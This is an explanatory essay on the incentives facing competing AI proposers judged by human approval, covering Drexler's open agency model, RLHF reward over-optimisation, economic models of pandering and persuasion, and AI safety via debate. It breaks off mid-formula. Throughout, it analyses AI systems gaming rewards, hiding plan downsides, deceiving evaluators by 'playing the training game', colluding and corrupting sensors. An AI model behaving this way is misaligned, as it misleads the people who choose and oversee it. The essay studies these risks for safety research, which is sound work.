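# Incentives created when AI proposers compete for human approval

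## How a system of competing proposers works

In a system of competing proposers, several AI systems each write a plan for reaching a goal that a person has set, and a person picks which plan to carry out. Writers on AI safety have proposed this as an alternative to having one AI system plan and carry out a whole task by itself. Nobody has to trust any single system very far, because a person who dislikes one plan can choose another. But if a system's plans win only when people like them, the system may come to write plans that people like, whether or not they would work.

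A proposer is an AI system that writes a plan and offers it for selection. The judge is the person, or sometimes the AI model, that decides which proposal wins. Approval is the judge's decision in favour of a proposal, made before anyone carries out the plan. True value is how good the plan would be if someone carried it out, by the standards of the people it serves.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, developed one version of this system, which he called the "open agency model". He contrasted it with a "unitary agent", a single AI system that has its own goals, makes plans that may be opaque to others, and acts on them. People might get only one chance to set such a system's goals correctly. Drexler would instead divide the work among many systems, much as an organisation divides it among departments. In his small-scale example, an AI system suggests travel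 itineraries, the traveller picks one, and only the reservations are left to delegate.

For something larger, take a city that wants protection from floods. Under the open agency model the work would go roughly like this:

1. The city council states its goal. The goal takes the form of a prompt, the input that a user gives to a generative model (an AI model that produces text, images or other output on request). The prompt can include a budget limit, a rough sketch or a precedent from another city.
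2. Several generative models write plans. The plans should differ in substance, and the council expects to discard most of them.
3. Critics and evaluators, which can also be AI systems, compare the plans and look for faults.
4. People choose a plan with the help of that advice.
5. Other AI systems carry out the plan in bounded steps, each with its own schedule and budget. Separate systems monitor the work and report on it, and the council revises the plan if the reports are bad.

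The original essay mostly describes proposers and critics as "diverse". Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), makes competition explicit throughout most of the structure. Models compete to produce the best proposals and critiques, advisers compete to identify problems for the humans who choose, and the systems that execute the plan compete to deliver on time and within budget. His more recent summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this structure to how human institutions take on big projects, where planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units do limited jobs under supervision.

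The model allows the proposers to be more expert than the judge. Drexler says that it describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that a very capable AI model could fill any or all of them. So a proposer might know far more than the council about hydrology and construction costs, and might also be far better at predicting which sentences a council will find reassuring. Drexler regards generative models as having no goals of their own, which is disputed, but a system can be good at producing persuasive text whether or not it has goals.

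The bounded steps limit the damage from a bad choice. If the first kilometre of wall costs twice what the proposer estimated, the monitors report it and the council can stop. This protects best against faults that show early. Most of the checkpoints come too soon to catch a fault that shows only in the fifteenth year, when the structure is complete and the money spent. The council can also reject plans before any work begins. Drexler remarks that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", which seems right as far as it goes, since an unclear plan is hard to check. But this tests only the explanation, so a clearly written plan with a bad cost estimate would pass.

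Drexler has a separate argument for why people could rely on the whole system without trusting its parts. It addresses the worry that the AI systems might collude, with critics letting the proposers' deceptions pass. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that help make collusion fragile: there are many systems, they have different histories and opposed objectives, their communication is restricted, a single defector can spoil the scheme, and each system faces a one-off decision rather than a long series in which the others can observe its behaviour. Drexler argues that a practical agency would have most of these features anyway, because people would want varied proposals and independent critics simply to get better results.

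This is a reasonable case against conspiracy, but competition for approval can cause problems without one. If each proposer separately tends to play down upkeep costs because councils prefer cheap plans, then every plan plays down upkeep, even if the proposers never communicate. Critics with opposed objectives might correct this, but the absence of collusion doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler counts "reward hacking" among the real risks that remain, and treats it as a problem for engineering and governance. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through errors in the reward signal rather than by doing the task well. To see how it could arise in a proposer, we need to know what a reward is and where it comes from.

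### Reward and human feedback

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores how good an action was. The word comes from the study of animal behaviour (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but a reward in an AI system need not involve anything like pleasure. In reinforcement learning, the system tries various actions, each action receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. If training leaves a proposer with a tendency because that tendency earned reward, we can call it a learned incentive.

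The reward in a board game is easy to define because the rules determine who won, but nobody can write a formula for a good flood plan or even a good letter. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore bases the reward on people's choices. Lambert describes three steps in the basic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they ask people to compare answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Then the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

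Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) illustrate the comparison step with a case from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one AI model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The dataset marks the second answer as preferred, but the label does not record whether the person chose it for its accuracy, its caution or its length. The reward model has to learn what people tend to like from thousands of such labels.

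The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training then finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. These scores measure approval, and they reflect true value only to the extent that the people who made the comparisons could see it.

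Training too hard against a reward model does harm because the reward model is only an approximation. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. The score keeps rising, but the real quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. His examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model being trained drifts far from its earlier behaviour. Lambert thinks this controls the problem but cannot eliminate it, because the reward will always be a learned approximation of what people want.

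Drexler suggests RLHF as a possible way of fitting models to their roles in the open agency model. He expects the structure of roles and tasks to contain any misalignment that remains. If developers use RLHF this way, they will have trained the proposers on human approval before any council sees a plan.

### Choosing without training

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model in a simpler way. A language model writes n answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Lambert mentions that related techniques are common in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use more computing power on each question.

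*RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on how to test reward models, notes that best-of-n operates when the model answers and does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A related procedure called rejection sampling begins the same way, often with 10 to 30 answers per request, but the developers then train the model on the winning answers. Someone watching only the choice of winners could not tell the two procedures apart.

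When a council chooses among AI-written plans, the process is similar to best-of-n sampling, except that the council's judgement replaces the reward model and the plans come from several different proposers rather than one model sampled many times. Here, "selection" means choosing one proposal from several without changing the systems that wrote them.

Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is good, but also the chance that one only looks good. Liu and colleagues warn that adding candidates can make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on limiting this effect, reports that performance commonly rises at first as candidates are added and then falls.

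### The gap between approval and true value

The judge in such a system compares descriptions of plans, not the plans themselves. Suppose three proposers have written flood-protection plans for the city, and someone with perfect knowledge could give each plan a true value out of 100. The council reads the documents and forms its own estimate of each plan's value, which is the plan's apparent value. The figures are invented to illustrate the difficulty.

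| Plan | True value | Apparent value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: higher embankments | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B: a movable barrier across the river | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| C: restored wetlands upstream | 40 | 55 | 15 |

Plan A's proposer set out all the costs, and the council judged the plan correctly. Plan B's proposer described the barrier well but mentioned its heavy upkeep in only one line near the end, which the council read without taking in. Plan C depends on farmers selling land that many of them will want to keep. The upkeep and the farmers' reluctance to sell are hidden downsides, meaning costs or risks that the judge does not notice when choosing a plan.

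The council picks the barrier, which appears to be worth 70 but is actually worth 50, when it could have had a plan worth 60. It correctly ranks the embankments above the wetlands and overestimates the three plans by only about 12 points on average, but it picks the plan it overestimates most. Liu and colleagues describe the same mechanism in reward models. A reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons it has seen, but optimisation can still concentrate on the answers it overrates by a large margin.

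Discounting every plan equally does not help much either. If the council knows that proposers exaggerate and takes 12 points off each plan, the apparent values become 48, 58 and 43, and the barrier still wins. Only information about a particular plan can change the order. Adding a fourth proposer does not necessarily help. A fourth plan with a true value of 80 and an apparent value of 85 would win and leave the city much better off, but one with a true value of 30 and an apparent value of 75 would also win.

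For some tasks, a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, and developers can base the reward on the result instead of on anyone's opinion. The council gets much slower and weaker evidence about a flood plan. It learns the construction costs within a few years and the upkeep costs within a decade or two, but it may never see the main benefit. If the city builds for a flood that has a one in a hundred chance of arriving in any year, the chance of thirty years passing without one is about 74%, so a badly designed barrier could look like a success for a generation. The council will also never find out how well the embankments would have worked, because it did not build them.

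Competition might increase the council's 20-point overestimate of the barrier, or it might be the best way to remove it. The barrier's proposer won because of those extra points, and the embankments' proposer lost because it didn't have them. If developers train the next generation of proposers on the winners, proposers will probably become less open about upkeep. But the embankments' proposer has a reason to tell the council about the barrier's upkeep, since doing so could win it the contract. Once the council takes the upkeep into account, its rating of the barrier drops to 50 and the best plan wins. The outcome then depends largely on whether rivals point out real flaws or just run each other down, and on whether a council that missed the upkeep can tell accurate criticism from unfair criticism.

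Developers can reward a proposer for being chosen, which they can observe the same afternoon, or they can use an outcome reward, which depends on what happens after the city carries out the plan. An outcome reward is closer to what the city wants, but for the flood plans most of the evidence would arrive decades after the developers needed it.

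## The view that competition for approval rewards persuasion over quality

A proposer rewarded for winning the council's approval can increase its reward by improving either the plan or the council's opinion of it. The pessimistic view of competing proposers is that improving the council's opinion will often earn more reward. Economists worked out much of the reasoning behind this view before anyone applied it to AI.

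### Effort goes where the reward is

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the framework also applies to systems built from language models, because they too involve hidden information and goals that may differ from the user's.

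In most early principal-agent models, the agent had a single task, so the problem was getting the agent to work hard enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They begin with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or teaching writing and speaking.

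Suppose an employer values two tasks but can measure only one, and the agent does not mind risk. The formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom give for the best rate of pay on the measured task then reduces to

best rate = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and d is ½, the best rate is 1, a third of the measured work's value. If d is 1 instead, the best rate is −1, so the employer should discourage the measured work.

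They get a more extreme result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure his care and attention to detail. If a job done without care is worth nothing, then any bonus for finishing on time draws all the builder's attention away from care, and the owner should pay a flat fee, assuming the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for one. They also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Unlike a flat fee, a contest in which the most approved plan takes the whole prize makes the reward depend entirely on approval.

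Suppose each proposer has ten hours to spend on a flood plan. An hour on substance, such as correcting the cost estimates, adds 3 points to the plan's true value and 2 to the council's approval. An hour on presentation adds 3 points to approval but nothing to true value. For an AI system, the hours stand for any scarce resource, such as computing time or space in the document.

Suppose each proposer has ten hours to divide between substance and presentation, and a council chooses the plan with the highest approval score. An hour of substance adds 3 points of true value and 2 of approval, while an hour of presentation adds 3 points of approval and no true value. A proposer who spends all ten hours on substance produces a plan with a true value of 30 and an approval score of 20. A rival who moves one hour to presentation scores 21 and wins with a plan worth 27. Another can beat that by moving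 two hours, and so on until everyone spends all ten hours on presentation. The winning plan then has an approval score of 30 and no true value, even though the council gives some credit for substance.

The incentive to persuade comes from competition as well as from the need for approval. A lone proposer that needed only 20 points to get a plan adopted could spend every hour on substance and still succeed. A proposer with rivals also has to outscore them, so it can't count on succeeding that way.

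Presentation usually has diminishing returns, though. A first hour spent making a muddled document readable might add more than a tenth hour spent choosing fonts. Suppose the first hour of work on presentation adds 3 points of approval, the second adds 1.5, and each later hour adds half as much as the one before, while work on substance still adds 2 points an hour.

| Hours on substance | Hours on presentation | True value | Approval if returns are constant | Approval if returns halve |
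|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 24 | 22 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 6.0 |

The best strategy is now to spend one hour on presentation and nine on substance. The city loses 3 points of true value but probably gets a plan it can read.

But substance can have diminishing returns too. Suppose that after six hours the proposer has fixed every fault the council could notice, and the only work left is checking the soil under the embankments. That work would still add 3 points an hour to true value, but nothing to approval. The fourth hour of presentation adds less than half a point to approval, but that is still more than checking the soil would add. The proposer therefore gets the most approval by spending six hours on substance and four on presentation, which lowers the plan's true value to 18.

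Sometimes work on one task makes the other easier. In that case, d is negative in the formula, and rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. For example, a proposer might build a detailed computer model of the river to show the council a convincing map of flooded streets. It can use the same model to decide how high the walls should be.

### Recommending the plan that looks better

An adviser may have reason to slant his recommendation even if he and the decision-maker agree about which project is better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who knows the value of each project and shares fully in the benefit of whichever one goes ahead. He and the decision-maker disagree only about doing nothing, which has some value to her, because she keeps the money, but none to him.

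In their numerical example, applied to the flood plans, the movable barrier is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances, and the embankments either 4 or 6. The adviser knows the actual values, but the council knows only the chances. The council values doing nothing at 5.25.

Suppose the adviser always recommends the better plan. He recommends the barrier only when it is worth 7, so the council accepts. He recommends the embankments only when the barrier is worth 1. The embankments are then worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, so the council would rather do nothing. The barrier is worth only 4 on average, less than the embankments' 5, but the council expects more from the barrier when he recommends it than from the embankments when he recommends them.

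This gives the adviser a reason to be dishonest. If the barrier is worth 1 and the embankments are worth 4, an honest recommendation gets him nothing, while recommending the barrier gets him 1. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues derive, he recommends the barrier 40% of the time in this situation. The council always accepts the barrier and accepts the embankments one time in four. The adviser then expects 1 from either recommendation, so he is willing to make either one. Because he recommends the embankments less often when they are worth only 4, their average value when recommended rises to 5.25, just enough for the council to consider them.

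The council gets 5.7 on average. It would get 6 if the adviser were always honest and it always accepted his advice. It could achieve this by promising in advance to accept any recommendation, but it would want to break the promise if he recommended the embankments.

If doing nothing is worth 5 or less, the adviser can be honest, because the council will accept either plan. If it is worth more than 5.5, the council ignores him. So a city that has to build something would get honest advice in this model, while one that needs some convincing would get pandering.

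The model has a single adviser, so it doesn't directly describe a contest. It seems most relevant to an earlier step, when each proposer decides which of several plans to submit. The model also assumes an adviser who weighs a plan's value against its chance of acceptance. The result is worrying because this adviser is so well-meaning. A proposer trained only on approval may have even less reason to prefer the better plan.

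### Misleading with true statements

The pandering adviser says something untrue, that the barrier is the better plan, but a proposer can also mislead while saying only true things. Suppose the barrier costs £6 million a year to maintain, in a city of 200,000 households. That is £300 million over fifty years, or about 58p per household per week. These figures describe the same expense, but a council might well approve the plan more readily if given the weekly one. The proposer can also choose whether to compare the upkeep with the damage from a great flood, which makes it look small, or with the upkeep of the embankments, which may make it look enormous.

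A group that decides by vote can end up worse off even if its members reason perfectly. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal to pass and designs the test that voters see before they decide. In one example, the politician's best test guarantees approval and leaves every voter worse off.

The same thing could happen with the barrier. Suppose it will benefit only one of the city's three districts, and nobody knows which. That district will gain 10 points, and the other two will lose 8 each because of the taxes. Each district expects to lose 2 on average, so all three councillors would vote against the plan. The proposer then offers a study that will identify one district that won't benefit. Whichever district that is, the other two now each have an even chance of benefiting. Each expects to gain 1 on average, so their councillors pass the plan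 by two votes to one. The study is accurate, but because the plan now always passes, every district is 2 points worse off on average than it would be without the study.

This depends on having several voters. Extra accurate information can't leave a single judge who reasons perfectly worse off on average, because they could ignore it. With a single judge, favourable framing has to rely on mistakes in reasoning, such as treating 58p a week as a smaller cost than £300 million.

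### The argument applied to AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that some goals are easier to pursue because progress toward them is easy to measure. For example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for reaching any easily measured goal. Another such goal is making someone feel less uncertain, as opposed to increasing their knowledge. A council's approval is also easy to measure.

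He expects people to notice the problem and improve their measures for a while. Eventually, improving them becomes too complicated for human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, which brings the problem back.

In a passage that another commenter quotes below the essay, Christiano also argues that a good appearance is easier to arrange than a good result. He considers an AI system that people judge by what their cameras and other sensors show, and says there are fewer constraints on what the sensors show than on what the world is like. But in the same discussion he is fairly hopeful about the near term. He thinks most ways of corrupting sensors would pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise, and that this defence would break down only "quite late". His median expectation is that people avoid catastrophe. Penalising such hints seems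 more useful against a falsified cost table than against a figure of 58p a week, which is accurate and so leaves nothing to detect.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful AI model called Alex on many different tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. Because the human judges make systematic errors, Alex sometimes gets a higher reward for deceiving them than for being honest. Cotra expects Alex to learn to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and disregarding what Magma intended whenever that conflicts with reward.

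Several of her examples apply to flood plans. People often invest too little in avoiding rare disasters, like quick fixes that cause long-term problems, and are slow to deal with harms that affect many people a little. Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day, which Magma would notice, but more fragile in a rare crisis. A flood barrier is only needed in a rare crisis, so a council could easily reward the wrong features.

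Cotra argues that if Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex's incentive will change but not disappear, because Alex will do best by exploiting whatever errors they still make. Straightforward honesty can at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if training includes no situation where Alex could see that deception would earn more reward. Some people have suggested to her that training might favour honesty anyway because it is a simpler strategy, but she thinks relying on this would be dangerous.

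Her argument shows that some incentive to deceive would remain, but not that it would be large. In the first version of the hours example, where returns are constant, a better council might give substance 3.1 points an hour instead of 2. The council would still make errors, and presentation would still earn 3 points an hour, but the proposers would do best by spending all ten hours on substance.

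Cotra also makes some deliberately simple assumptions, including that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. She uses these as a starting point for discussion and doesn't claim they are true. Alex is a single generalist, and she sets aside the specialised systems Drexler has in mind, though she expects her broad conclusions to hold in more realistic cases. She doesn't think a little manipulation of evaluators would be catastrophic by itself, since students, consultants and politicians already do it. She worries mainly about what a system with this strategy would do once it had real power, but the manipulation itself is already a problem for a council choosing a flood plan.

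Alex knows a lot about its judges, but training on winning plans can strengthen a slant even in a proposer that doesn't understand its judges. Wen and colleagues, and El and Zou, have tested language models for such effects.

### When a good plan is the cheapest way to persuade

This can happen only if the council's errors are predictable. If they were random, proposers could not exploit them, and improving the plan would still be the best way to raise its expected approval.

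Proposers also have to be able to find the errors in human judgement. They can learn to do this through training, without any theory of human psychology, given enough judgements and a record of which plans won. A proposer that faces an unfamiliar council only once has less information about it, though the council probably shares many weaknesses with the people whose choices trained the proposer.

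Finally, exploiting an error has to take less effort than winning the same amount of approval by improving the plan. One objection is that a good plan is often the easiest way to persuade. If the embankments will cost £40 million, their proposer only has to show the calculation. A proposer who wants to claim that a £60 million barrier will cost £40 million has to invent consistent figures for steel, labour and land, and hope that nobody checks them.

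This reply is convincing when the council can check the most important claims, when the plan still has visible faults that are easy to fix, or when the work that improves the plan also produces the evidence for it. Many first drafts probably meet at least one of these conditions. The reply becomes less convincing as the proposers improve. If they have all fixed every fault the council could notice, their plans differ only in presentation and in things the council can't see. Presentation then decides the winner, and a more confident tone could be enough to win.

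The economist Robin Hanson objected more broadly in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fears do not fit the economic literature on agency failures. In an example quoted in Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Hanson describes a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing a smarter agent. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that economists' findings don't transfer easily to AI, partly because their models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals. If so, we should also be careful about using the multitask and pandering models to support the pessimistic view.

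Hanson and Christiano could both be partly right. Suppose a smarter proposer also spends six hours on work the council can see and four on presentation, but gets twice as much done per hour. The winning plan's true value rises from 18 to 36, so the city is better off. But the best possible plan is now worth 60 instead of 30, so the shortfall grows from 12 points to 24. These figures assume that the neglected work would only have improved an already sound plan. If that work was checking the soil under the embankments, the wall might collapse in the first serious flood, and the rest of the plan would be worth very little.

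## The view that competition forces proposers to be informative

In the hours example, a proposer could raise its score only by working on its own plan or how it presented that plan. In a real contest, it could also tell the council about faults in its rivals' plans, such as the barrier's heavy upkeep. The optimistic view is that some proposer will nearly always have a reason to tell the judge what the judge has missed. This view also comes from economics and starts from a result about one party with something to hide.

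### Unravelling

Suppose the barrier's annual upkeep is equally likely to be £1, £2, £3, £4, £5 or £6 million. The proposer knows the figure and holds an engineer's certificate that proves it. It can show the certificate or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. The council prefers low upkeep.

1. If proposers never showed certificates, the council would assume the average, £3.5 million. A proposer whose figure is £1, £2 or £3 million does better by showing the certificate.
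2. Silence then means £4, £5 or £6 million, an average of £5 million, so a proposer whose figure is £4 million shows the certificate too.
3. Silence now means £5 or £6 million, an average of £5.5 million, so a proposer whose figure is £5 million also shows it.
4. Only a proposer whose figure is £6 million keeps quiet, and the council knows exactly what the silence means.

Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It can happen without a rival, but only if the proposer can prove the figure at no cost, and the council knows the certificate exists and suspects the worst when nobody shows it. If many proposers never commission an engineer, a proposer with a bad figure can pass as one of them. If the council doesn't notice that the upkeep is missing, it goes on assuming £3.5 million and the process stops at the first step.

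Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties, while an unsophisticated or poorly informed one can't generally rely on it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the decision-maker's lack of sophistication.

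*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states that if, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known, then the only equilibrium is one where all the facts come out. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.) Suppose the council believes the barrier's upkeep is £3.5 million when it is really £6 million. The mistake hurts the embankments' proposer, who can correct it. If the upkeep is really £1 million, the barrier's proposer will correct the mistake. Because only one of the two plans can win the contract, any mistake that affects the choice hurts one of the proposers. The council only has to read the proof a proposer gives it, rather than work out what silence means.

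This still requires the injured proposer to have the proof and someone to gain from each disclosure. If both plans rely on the same outdated measurements of the river, a correction may hurt both equally, so neither proposer would have a reason to offer it. Economists have found similar problems in consumer markets.

Proof can also be expensive to get. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) in which a principal pays agents to gather information, can't observe their effort, and bases their pay only on the final decision. In that model, two advocates with opposing interests serve the principal better than one unbiased investigator. This result is encouraging for a contest in which proposers earn a reward only if the council chooses them. But when several parties would benefit from the same investigation, each may wait for another to pay for it. For example, the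 proposers of the embankments and the wetlands would both like someone to study the barrier's upkeep.

### Competing with evidence

The unravelling argument assumes the proposer already knows the facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica study senders who don't yet know the facts and have to decide what to investigate, with the results made public. They show that in this setting, competition can reduce how much information people get.

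In their example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can test its own drug, which tells every patient whether it works for them, or test nothing. The companies' shares of all patients are:

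| | Company 2 tests nothing | Company 2 tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 tests nothing** | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, company 2: 20% |
| **Company 1 tests its drug** | Company 1: 20%, company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Both companies would sell more if both ran tests, because the cautious patients would start buying. But each company does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise joint sales, they would test both drugs.

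The result changes if each company can test its rival's drug. Doing so raises a company's own share from 25% to 40%, and full information becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected", which holds when each sender, whatever the others reveal, can alone raise the total information to any more informative outcome the group could produce. Under this condition, collusion never produces a more informative outcome than competition. If it did, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome and could supply the missing information alone. When the condition fails, competition produces less information than collusion for some sender preferences.

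For the flood plans, this suggests giving every proposer the same river data, cost records and engineering models, so that each can examine the others' plans as thoroughly as its own. A proposer that can investigate only its own plan is in the same position as the drug companies.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that senders act at the same time. If senders take turns, each may withhold information for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. For example, the embankments' proposer might not mention the barrier's upkeep if the barrier's proposer could respond with a report on the soil. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no sender can obscure the others' information with useless messages. This is a strong assumption for AI systems, which can write thousands of pages in an afternoon.

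Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015), in *Limited Capacity in Project Selection*, are more optimistic about proposers who produce evidence only about their own plans. In their model, two applicants for funding each design a test of their own project, such as a pilot study, and must show the funder both the design and the result. Suppose each project has a 30% chance of being good, and the funder is willing to fund any project at least 40% likely to be good.

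If the funder can afford both projects, each applicant designs a test that every good project passes, along with just enough bad ones that exactly 40% of passing projects are good. Three-quarters of projects pass. The funder is then indifferent between paying for a project that passes and refusing it, so it gains nothing from the tests.

If the funder can afford only one project, convincing it that a project is 40% likely to be good is no longer enough, because the rival might reach 41%. Boleslavsky and Cotton's formulas give an equilibrium in which each test shows half the time that the project is certainly bad. The other half of the time, the test leaves the funder between 40% and 80% sure that the project is good. If the funder gains 0.6 from a good project and loses 0.4 on a bad one, its expected gain rises from zero to about 0.17. That is a little more than half of the roughly 0.31 it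 would gain if it knew for certain which projects were good.

The tests become fully informative only when both projects are likely enough to be good from the start. Each applicant's test becomes more informative, or at least no less so, as the rival's project looks more promising. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, find that each proposer also discloses more as the number of proposers grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

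The main reason the drug companies reveal nothing, while these applicants reveal so much, seems to be that the companies have to choose between a perfect test and none. Suppose one of them could instead run a mild test that about 95% of patients pass, and that raises a passing patient's chance of benefiting from 20% to 21%. It would win about 95% of the patients who always buy, instead of half of them. The rival would need a slightly harder test to win them back, and so on. Proposers who can choose how much to prove can therefore compete by each revealing slightly more than the other.

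Laboratory results depend on whether proposers compete with evidence or with claims alone. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, an experiment with the same title as Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper, found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one. In *Project Selection and Competitive Cheap Talk*, participants could say whatever they liked about the value of their own projects. The paper predicted that competition would make honesty harder to sustain, and its results broadly supported that prediction.

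Better evidence does not guarantee better plans either. In a model by Boleslavsky and Carlin, more informative evaluations tend to reduce the effort designers put into the quality of their projects, so the funder may carry out fewer valuable ones.

In most of these models, the funder knows how each applicant designed its test and draws the correct conclusion from the result. Presentation therefore has no effect on the funder, and applicants can compete only on evidence. On the pessimistic view, proposers will look for easier ways to win, but these models don't include any.

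### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to judge arguments too complicated for a person to check in full. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a question, and a human judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither side has any reason to cover for the other. Irving et al. hope that the best strategy is to be honest, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

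For example, suppose the barrier's proposer claims that upkeep will cost £1 million a year. Its opponent can object that the figure leaves out repainting the gates, without having to refute the whole document, and the proposer then has to defend that one point. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten more, there are a million claims six levels down. But the debate passes through only one claim at each level, and the judge has to check only the last one.

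Irving and colleagues support this view with an analogy from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems need. With advice from a single AI system, a judge who can do a limited amount of checking can settle questions whose answers have short proofs (the class NP). With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes questions such as whether a player can force a win in certain board games, where a winning strategy has to work against every possible reply.

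However, debaters may be unable to play perfectly. A dishonest debater might support the £1 million figure with a hundred component estimates, at least one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the total is too low, perhaps because similar barriers cost far more, and still be unable to find the error. If it attacks an estimate at random, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. The dishonest side can produce such an argument with little computing, while the honest side may need an impossible amount to find the error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Judges can't solve it by rejecting every argument of this length, because they would reject honest ones too.

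Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

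The estimator no longer has to find the error and can instead say that each of the hundred estimates is 99% likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the total. A prover that built the argument without knowing where the error lies will struggle to show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses.

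The most important assumption is stability, which means roughly that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose all hundred estimates are correct, but the estimator gives each one 99%. The combined probability is again 37%, and the prover can object only that each probability is one percentage point too low. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can tolerate small errors in the probabilities, such as a few independent methods that all give about the same figure for the upkeep. Some true claims may not have such an argument.

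Debate rewards each proposer only when the judge chooses it, which is the same incentive that worried the pessimists. The hope that debate will make proposers honest depends on the judge being able to correctly decide the small point that the debate finally narrows to. That assumption seems reasonable when the point is the price of paint, but less so when it is whether farmers upstream will agree to sell their land.

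### Misaligned systems that compete to influence a user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can do well with several AI systems whose goals all differ from hers. In their model, the user and each system have a utility function, which assigns a number to how good an outcome is by their own standards. Each system's utility depends on what the user does, and being chosen matters only as a way of influencing that.

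Their main condition concerns the systems as a group. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to U_k be the utility functions of the k AI systems. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

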